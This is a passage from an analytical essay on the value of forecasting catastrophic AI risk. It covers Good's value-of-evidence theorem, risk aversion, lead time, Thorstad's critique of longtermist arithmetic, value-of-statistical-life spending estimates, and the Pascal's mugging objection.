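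Good's answer was that using more evidence leads to better choices on average. Torsell (2024) shows in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that others had reached similar results earlier. The Polish logician Hosiasson published hers in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey left his in an unpublished note.

The theorem says that if evidence is free, the expected utility of looking at it and then choosing is at least as high as the expected utility of choosing now. Utility here is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The proof generalises the first table above. For each act *j* and each possible signal *k*, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the utility of doing *j* when *k* occurs, averaged over the possible states of the world and multiplied by the probability of *k*. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for every signal, and can get at best the largest column total.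 Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each signal separately. Since a sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums:

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

Looking first is strictly better than acting without looking, unless the same act is best whatever the signal, in which case the two are equally good. In this sense, a forecast that cannot change any action has no value. It might still make people's beliefs more accurate, but it is hard to see how that alone would create a duty to produce it.

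The theorem allows for cases in which true evidence leads to a worse outcome. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) gives an example. You think that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to you, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you plan to stay in. Then you learn that it is not raining, which raises the average for going out to 10, so you go out. It is windy, and you get 6 instead of 8. Even so, a plan to check for rain before choosing has an expected value of 9.33, compared with 8 for staying in, because the gain on sunny days outweighs the loss on windy ones.

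The proof assumes that the person maximises expected utility and, on seeing evidence, adopts the probabilities they previously held conditional on it. It also assumes that looking costs nothing, does not affect the thing observed, and leaves the same options open afterwards. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. AI forecasting could violate several of these assumptions. Forecasters need salaries, though one can subtract these from the benefit. A published forecast might change how fast companies build AI. People might also overreact to alarms, just as a teacher who knows which student wrote an essay may mark it less fairly.

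The evidence must also be true, and exactly one of the possible messages must be true in any situation. Pettigrew shows what can go wrong otherwise. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will tell you "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, "teal or ochre". You are offered a bet that wins 3 units if it is teal and loses 2 if it is not. Before asking, you should refuse, because the bet loses a third of a unit on average. But if you take either answer at face value, you will think teal has a 50% chance and accept. You would do better not to ask, or to work out what the owner would have said in each case. Readers of AI forecasts also need to work out what the forecaster would have said in other cases, since a warning is no reason to change one's mind if it would have been issued regardless of the evidence.

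### Can it be rational to refuse free evidence?

Some philosophers reject the assumption that rational people maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak, for example, argues that a person may rationally give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Her *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) shows that such a person can rationally decline evidence, because the risk of being misled may outweigh the benefit of being well informed.

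*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains the theory with a lottery of 100 tickets. The first option pays $1,000 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. An option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the chance of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person might use the square of that chance, which is smaller.

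For this person, the second option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so they prefer the certain $1,000. Now someone offers to tell them whether their ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, the second option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so they will switch. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore means taking the second option, which they currently think is worse, so they would rather not know.

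Under the same rule, doing nothing about the 1% threat in the worked example is worth −500 + 0.99² × 500, or −9.95, to the risk-averse person. Getting the forecast and following it is worth about −3.04. The forecast is therefore worth about 6.91 to them, twice what it is worth to someone who maximises expected utility, because it makes the worst outcome less likely.

The risk-averse person would refuse a forecast in a different situation. Suppose the probability of the threat is 2%. Their threshold is only about 1%, so they are already preparing, which means a sure loss of 10. A poor forecaster, who catches 80% of real threats but also raises false alarms half the time, offers to help. If the forecaster raises no alarm, the probability falls to 0.8% and they will stop preparing. Before they hear the forecast, the plan of acting on it is worth about −11.5 to them, which is worse than −10,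 so they should turn the forecaster away. Someone who maximises expected utility would gain 2.94 by accepting. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the general point that declining evidence makes sense when you are already confident and the evidence on offer is weak.

Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that even this refusal makes sense only if people can't commit themselves in advance. Someone who could resolve to keep preparing whatever the forecaster said would lose nothing by listening.

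Another exception involves people who dislike unknown probabilities. In a well-known example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer bets with known odds. If they learn that the drawn ball is not yellow, both choices become a choice between red and black, so they must change their mind about one of them. Pettigrew shows that, when facing that choice, they would pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. This may matter for AI, because nobody knows the true odds of catastrophe.

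Neither exception weakens the argument for forecasting much. Buchak's theory can justify ignoring weak evidence of safety when a defence is already in place, but the argument is for people who are doing little or nothing because the threat seems improbable, and aversion to risk usually gives them a reason to investigate the threat.

### Lead time

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. If a defence takes 20 years to build and the threat will arrive in 30, the alarm must come within the next 10. Suppose that half of the correct alarms in the worked example come too late, and nobody can tell which ones. Responding to alarms still costs 1.08 on average but averts a loss of only 2.25 instead of 4.5, so the value of the forecast falls from 3.42 to 1.17. If fewer than 24% of correct alarms come in time, the forecast is worth nothing.

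Forecasters can often give earlier warnings only by accepting more false ones. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* describes this tradeoff for systems that detect an earthquake as it begins. In one hypothetical case, an immediate alert gives people up to 48 seconds before light shaking might reach them, but the shaking may never come. Waiting until the earthquake's size is clearer leaves them 8 seconds. In December 1974, officials in China warned of an earthquake in Liaoning province, and people slept outside in the snow for two days, but the expected earthquake did not come. On 4 February 1975 officials ordered another evacuation, and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck that evening. Schulze and colleagues report that the evacuation saved many lives.

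Lead time is central to an early argument for working on AI risk. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted more research because making smarter-than-human AI safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. He admitted that the problem might be easier, like that of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the world had dealt with fairly quickly.

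In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell makes the point with another story about aliens, which Will Henshall retells in a profile for *Time*. An alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The reply is funny because a distant date is clearly no excuse for delay once one believes the message. But the story leaves out the difficult part of the argument. The aliens announce that they are coming and roughly when, while the six-step argument is supposed to work even if there is only a small chance that anything is coming.

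Muehlhauser's argument also supports starting slow safety work now, based on whatever probability of dangerous AI one already has, rather than forecasting first. If the work takes 30 years and forecasters can see only five years ahead, anyone who waits for their warning will start 25 years late. Muehlhauser himself thought that nobody could confidently say when human-level AI would arrive. A forecast of how long the safety work will take would still help in deciding whether to start now.

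Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that waiting leaves every option open. The organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday can cancel on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast, but cancelling on Friday costs more. In the example of the 3% threat, waiting had an expected cost of only 2.74 when late preparation cost no more and worked as well as early preparation. If preparing after the forecast instead costs 30 and averts only half of the loss, waiting has an expected cost of about 12, even with the best response to the forecast. Preparing now costs 10, so it is better to act at once.

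One can also start the defence now and fund forecasts to help decide whether to continue it. This is harder when the measures cannot be reversed, or when they need more public support than a mere possibility of danger can attract.

### If arrival is only years away

The argument from lead time depended on advanced AI being far off, which many people no longer believe. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, work on a defence that takes 30 years should have started in 2000, and no forecast can help with it now. In Henshall's profile, Russell says that what matters is whether general-purpose AI arrives before people work out how to make it safe, and that he now thinks this much more likely than he once did.

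Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, it may arrive before much of the preparation they recommend is done. They call this "an argument for urgency" rather than an argument against preparing. That is correct for any measure that can still be finished in time, or that would help even if unfinished. Hurrying the other measures would not help, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

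Some preparations also have to come before a period of very fast change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the examples of power-sharing agreements and reforms to slow-moving institutions, which may be possible only before an intelligence explosion begins. The paper imagines the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier choice. Such haste would do less harm if people had already thought through their options. But advanced AI might also solve some problems better than we could today, so a shortage of time is a reason to concentrate on the problems we cannot leave to it.

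Short-range forecasting is easier in one respect, because its questions can be checked sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasts covering only the next one to five years could still save an enormous number of lives in expectation. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who revise their short-range estimates quickly, in time for others to make small policy changes, rather than visionaries who can see decades ahead. But a five-year forecast can only prompt a defence that takes less than five years, so their argument does not justify the decades-long programme Muehlhauser had in mind.

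For short timescales, Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent monitoring instead of annual reports, and plans that specify in advance which events should make people reconsider. Two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects without help and AI taking over more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to detect the second, and AI companies may not want to reveal it. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic came close to this kind of monitoring, despite its redactions.

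An alarm also has little value if nobody knows what to do when it sounds. Sarma and colleagues observe that a forecast giving an event a 20% chance provides little information about whether any particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the expected date would change if governments invested differently or reached a diplomatic agreement. In the worked example the benefit of preparing was known, but people disagree about how much any defence against AI would help, so forecasters would need to estimate that as well as the threat.

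## How large must the stakes be for the argument to work?

The larger the loss, the smaller the probability that justifies acting. Some philosophers measure the "immense loss" in the third premise by counting everyone who might otherwise have lived, which produces astronomical figures. Governments deciding how much to spend on safety usually count only the people who would die. Many people doubt that it is a loss if future people never exist, so the argument will persuade them only if the deaths alone are a large enough loss.

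### Counting future people

In a well-known 2013 calculation, Nick Bostrom assumed that humanity never leaves Earth, keeps a population of one billion, and lasts another billion years. The future then contains 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Extinction now would prevent all of them. Lowering its probability by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

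Bostrom considered this a conservative case because it leaves out space settlement and digital people. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) includes both. Its estimates run from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for another million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital people fill the Milky Way. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives, so the probabilities of the smaller futures have little effect on the expected total.

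Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter more than anything else about our most important decisions today. They defend it both as a claim about value and as a claim about what we ought to do. They compare work for the far future with malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. Chalmers's hundred researchers would cost $20 million a year, enough to save 5,000 people with bednets. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the researchers would do as much good by lowering the chance of extinction by one in two trillion, a change too small for anyone to detect.

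### A dangerous future is a short one

David Thorstad, who also disputes the intelligence explosion, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think extinction is likely should expect a much smaller future. Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. Humanity gets the value of the first century only if it survives that century, the value of the second only if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the future is:

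*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the series is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to four centuries. If someone removes all of this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries, the series becomes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to five, a gain of one century. At a risk of 1% per century, the total rises from 99 centuries to 100, so the gain is again one. Removing all of this century's risk is never worth more than one extra century of human life, however high or low the risk.

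This makes Bostrom's result much smaller. If each century has a billion people and a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 50 lives, compared with his hundred million. Even if the risk is only 0.1% per century, the same cut is worth 10,000 lives.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, traces much of the difference to a confusion between the risk over humanity's whole future and the risk in a single century. Bostrom's calculation works only if the 10⁻⁸ is a change in humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in each of the ten million centuries below about 1.8 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. *Contra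 Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* illustrates how small risks accumulate with a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. People alive now can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably not the risk in the year 500 million.

Thorstad also applied these corrections to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. The most favourable of the estimate's three models put the cost at between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad's corrected figure is between $250 and $1,000, assuming that total risk is 20% per century and that the programme helps only in this century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

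Low birth rates may further reduce the number of future people. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, two to four times the number now alive. The projection leaves out digital people, whose numbers would not depend on human birth rates.

### Will the danger pass?

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high. If humanity will be safe after a short dangerous period, surviving that period would gain it a very long future. Thorstad accepts this reasoning, but the gain depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century.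 Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend should spend heavily on surviving it, but someone who faces those odds every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe soon enough, but he explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI will, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage other risks. This is a serious gap for the present argument, because if advanced AI either destroys humanity or protects it from most other dangers, its arrival would end the dangerous period, and getting through it safely could be worth a great deal. This reply still works only if the later risk is extremely low, and there is little evidence about whether it would be.

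We may also be unsure which kind of future to expect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million after this century. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is then worth about 100,000 lives instead of 50, and nearly all of them come from the 1% scenario. Someone can make the number as big as they like by adding less likely scenarios with larger populations. This leads towards fanaticism, the view that any guaranteed good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good.

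The astronomical version can also demand far too much of people now alive. Shulman and Thornley say in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but their argument counts only the deaths a catastrophe would cause.

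### Counting people who are already here

Economists use the value of a statistical life to decide how much reducing the risk of death is worth. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Researchers estimate such amounts from surveys, sales of products like smoke alarms, and the extra wages people demand for dangerous work. US agencies use figures of around $10 million.

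About 340 million people live in the United States. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 340 of them in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 billion, or $10 per person. This figure excludes the value of saving foreigners and people not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and to reduce by at least 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount this total at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade,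 which leaves $646 billion. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. On assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

The weak point is the estimated 0.1 percentage-point reduction in risk. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That is plausible but a guess. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000.

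### Jones's models

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) recommends far larger sums for AI alone. He begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

Jones's model has one danger, which either kills everyone after about ten years or never does. People in the model care only about themselves. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65%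 of the simulations and zero in a third. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion as at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

These sums look too large given Jones's own assumptions. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, their risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The problem seems to be that the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life ten times too valuable compared with the spending. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the main case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so it would be best to spend nothing. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%, compared with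 about 0.24% in the published model.

AI safety could still be a bargain, because Jones assumed how much safety a dollar buys. He supposes that spending a year's GDP, roughly $31 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley suppose that spending $400 billion would lower the broader risk they consider by a tenth of a point. Jones's assumption makes each point of risk reduction about thirty times as expensive as theirs does. Nobody has measured either figure, so research that only narrowed this gap could save a government from a very expensive mistake.

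### Can the value of a life be scaled up like this?

Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from small changes in risk, often around one in 10,000. That value can't be applied to very large risks, since few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death. Even a 1% risk implies a payment of $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones answers that people would be protecting forty or more years of remaining life, so comparing the payment with one year's income is misleading. This problem with large risks hardly affects the $3.4 billion figure, because one in a million is smaller than the risks agencies usually study, and most Americans can afford $10.

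A more serious worry is that nobody knows whether a research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, whereas engineers know roughly how many deaths a crash barrier prevents. This is a reason to distrust the probability, but not the value assigned to a life. There is also some room for error, since a reduction a hundred times smaller than one in a million would still be worth $34 million to Americans, enough to pay Chalmers's researchers for a year and a half.

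American researchers often use a lower value when they assess medical treatments, about $50,000 for each year of healthy life. At that rate, Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost $400 billion and bring only about $206 billion of benefits. They reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and hasn't been updated since the mid-1990s. Allowing for inflation and growth would raise it to more than $100,000, and at $100,000 the benefits are $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At least under their most cautious assumptions, then, the case for the package depends heavily on which value a government adopts.

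Extinction also differs from road accidents because everyone dies at once. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's own risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people see a difference. For anyone who thinks extinction is worse, the $3.4 billion is a minimum. The figure also covers only deaths. If AI systems permanently took power from humanity but left everyone alive, that would still be an existential catastrophe, and valuing it would require a separate estimate of how much people would pay to avoid it.

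### The price of stopping AI

People now alive would also lose something if governments stopped AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calculates how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for 10% annual growth instead of the usual 2%. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds about the same amount to their welfare, a risk of up to 35% is acceptable. If welfare has a ceiling no matter how high income rises, the acceptable risk drops to about 5%, or 2% if people approach the ceiling faster.

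These limits rise to 29% and 26.5% if AI also halves death rates, because a longer life directly offsets a chance of dying early. The estimates of the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives ran from 0.4% to 25%. So a person who cares mostly about the present population, and expects AI to transform medicine, could accept even the highest estimate and still oppose a ban.

Caring more about the future does not always favour caution. In Jones's model, it pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only economic growth. But if AI also halves death rates, caring more about the future can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones notes that the model leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Someone who would accept a 5% risk if the only alternative was never having advanced AI might still prefer to wait ten years and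 face a 1% risk.

### Forecasting compared with prevention

The table shows what three programmes would have to achieve to be worth their cost to Americans, at $10 million per life and without discounting. The first is to employ Chalmers's hundred researchers for 30 years. The second is to spend $10 billion, Shulman and Thornley's upper figure for AI safety and governance. The third, in the last column, is to spend Jones's 1% of GDP every year for ten years. The last three rows use the low, middle and high estimates of the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2056 and causes a catastrophe, on the simplifying assumption that the catastrophe kills everyone.

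| | Hundred researchers | AI safety and governance | 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $600 million | $10 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| Necessary cut in extinction risk | 1 in 5.7 million | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Catastrophes it must avert if the risk is 0.08% | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 270 | More than all of them |
| If the risk is 3% | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33 |
| If the risk is 24% | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 260 |

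Discounting weakens the case for the programmes, but not by enough to change the conclusion about the researchers. At the lowest risk, with a discount rate of 7% a year and the whole benefit coming after 30 years, the researchers would have to avert about one in 1,400 catastrophes. That is a reasonable hope for a team whose work could influence much larger budgets, though nobody can demonstrate that the team would achieve it.

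Any response to the forecasts must also be worth its cost. At a risk of 0.08%, spending 1% of GDP would be a waste even if it made AI perfectly safe. At a risk of 3%, the same spending would be worthwhile if it removed one thirty-third of the danger. People who care only about the present population can therefore disagree completely about expensive prevention because they estimate the risk differently, which gives them a strong reason to pay for a better estimate.

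A charitable donor should apply a stricter test than a government because the donor has cheaper ways to save lives. At $4,000 per life, $600 million spent on bednets would save 150,000 people. To save as many in expectation from a world population of eight billion, the researchers would have to avert one in 43 catastrophes if the risk is 0.08%, or one in 1,600 if it is 3%. One in 43 is a lot to expect of a hundred people, though one in 1,600 is not obviously too much. A government that already pays $10 million to prevent a death can justify funding the researchers at either level of risk without counting future people. A donor probably can't justify choosing them over bednets unless the risk is closer to 3% or future people count for something.

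## Is the argument a Pascal's mugging?

A large enough loss can justify spending money on even a very small chance of preventing it. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants the money can describe a larger loss. Critics who think the case for studying advanced AI works this way call it a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed robber asks for money by making an unlikely claim about enormous stakes.

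### From the wager to the mugging

In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should bet that God exists. A believer gains an eternity of happiness if God exists, and loses only some pleasures and some time at church if not. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite gain, gives an infinite expected value, so Pascal's conclusion is the same whether the chance that God exists is one in two or one in a trillion.

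The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is that there are too many possible gods. Several religions promise eternal happiness to their followers and eternal punishment to everyone else. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds the possibility of a god who hides from the world and punishes anyone who believes anyway. Betting on any of these gods has an infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

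Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, which gave the problem its name, replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still.

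Yudkowsky's point was that, under a standard formal version of Occam's razor, the threat grows faster than its probability falls. This version halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. For illustration, suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Adding an arrow might take ten more bits, which divides the probability by about 1,000. But going from two arrows to three raises the number of victims from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The expected loss therefore grows with every arrow.

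Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI that calculated in this way but lacked the human instinct to dismiss the stranger, and he admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a version with smaller numbers, written as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to bring back ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal thinks the chance of that is perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal answers that the mugger is even less likely to keep that promise, a sensible reply that would work against most swindlers.

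The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. If he has them, a large promise is as easy to keep as a small one. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return. The expected profit is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1, or 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

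Pascal's arithmetic is correct. He loses because he thinks twice as much happiness is always twice as good, judges gambles only by their expected value, and will not give the mugger's story a probability of zero. Once he names a probability, however small, the mugger can promise enough happiness to make up for it.

### The case against the AI argument

The argument's fifth premise, about cheap steps against immense losses, sets no lower limit on the probability. The people who want funding also supply the estimate of the loss, and nobody has ever observed a loss of this kind. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes meeting numerous people who argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability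 of success" would be enough. On that reasoning, a charity would not need any evidence that its work succeeds.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour builds a mugging from the literature on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says the brewery that made Pascal's beer is also developing the only useful vaccine, but will lose its electricity before finishing it unless someone spends another £2. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance, and the rest of the story a one in a million chance if the plague is real, so the chance that it is all true is one in a quadrillion. But he has just read that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, a figure from Bostrom's calculation, so buying the stranger a pint saves an expected ten lives.

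Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway. The mugger lets him divide the expected benefit by 100, which still leaves a tenth of a life for the price of a pint. This story is harder to dismiss than one about magic because plagues, vaccines and unpaid bills all exist. Pascal could also tell a similar story about almost anything he does. For example, the mugger warns him against driving to one particular shop because he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war.

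The same difficulty arises in decisions about real research. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses a speculative hypothesis involving alternatives to quantum theory and the future of intelligence. Its author thinks that even a credence a thousand times lower than his own would justify funding research, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging requires a very large discount. A critic can fairly ask what evidence would count against funding the research if making the hypothesis a thousand times less likely would not change the decision.

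### A likely catastrophe can still be a mugging

Many people who work on AI reply that the catastrophe is not improbable. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety gave its author figures such as 10%, 20% and 50% when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years, and that nobody said one in a sextillion. The author's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people reason about chances of this size all the time.

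Pointing out that the danger from AI is realistic is a good reply to someone who thinks it is as fanciful as the mugger's magic, but whether the argument is a mugging depends on the probability that paying would prevent the harm. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying in surgery tomorrow, and a stranger offers to save her by snapping his fingers for $100. It would be foolish to pay him, even though the danger is real. Similarly, AI could have a 50% chance of killing everyone while a donation to a forecasting team had almost no chance of preventing it.

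A high estimate of catastrophe is more relevant to what governments should do than to what individuals should do. Governments can pass laws, fund thousands of researchers and negotiate with each other, so they could very likely change a 3% risk noticeably. An individual choosing a charity or a career can't assume that their choice would have a noticeable effect.

### How small is one person's share?

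Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, argues that the chance of making a difference is small in the way that a voter's chance of deciding an election is small. In his example, someone in the field might believe that there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that people can make it safe if they work on the problem harder and earlier. They might also believe that five suitable people who spend their careers on it would raise the odds of success by 1% of that 30%. Together, the five would have a 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 17,000 each.

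Wiblin accepts that these numbers may be far too optimistic, but thinks critics should then dispute the numbers instead of calling the argument a mugging. The 1% figure is certainly out of date. He justified it partly by noting that five people would add 20% to the effort at the time, which implies a field of about 25 people. If 2,500 people now do this work, and a newcomer's effect shrinks in proportion, each person's share falls to about one in 1.7 million.

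People often take precautions against risks of about that size. Airlines train pilots for engine failures that most of them will never experience. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because an engine failed, and a pilot who skipped one training session would probably come to no harm. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to end humanity, although the chance of such a collision this century is around one in a million or less. These precautions might be wasteful, but the low probability isn't enough to show that without comparing their costs with their benefits.

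Suppose that 1,000 forecasters together have a 1% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chance that their work averts a catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and each member's equal share of that is 1 in 10 million. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the group saves an expected 800,000 lives, or 800 per member. If each forecaster costs $200,000 a year, the group would cost $6 billion over 30 years, or $7,500 per expected life saved. Bednets cost less, at about $4,000 per life saved, but US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million.

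Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would refuse to join this group. If all 1,000 people reasoned that way, they would give up a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, which none of them considers too small to matter. Any rule for ignoring small chances therefore has to specify whether it applies to each person or to the whole group.

A forecaster's chance of making a difference is small because many people divide a much larger chance between them, as voters do. Pascal can't defend paying the mugger this way, because if 1,000 people each handed over a wallet, the mugger would be no more likely to have magical powers, and their joint chance would still be about one in 10 quadrillion.

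This defence depends on the joint 1% chance, which is an invented figure. Analysts can use polls and past elections to estimate a voter's chance of deciding the result, but nobody has a record of how often forecasting teams avert catastrophes. If the joint chance were one in a trillion, the whole group would be in Pascal's position. The equal split is also a simplification, since the thousandth forecaster probably adds less than the tenth.

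### The chance of a vast future

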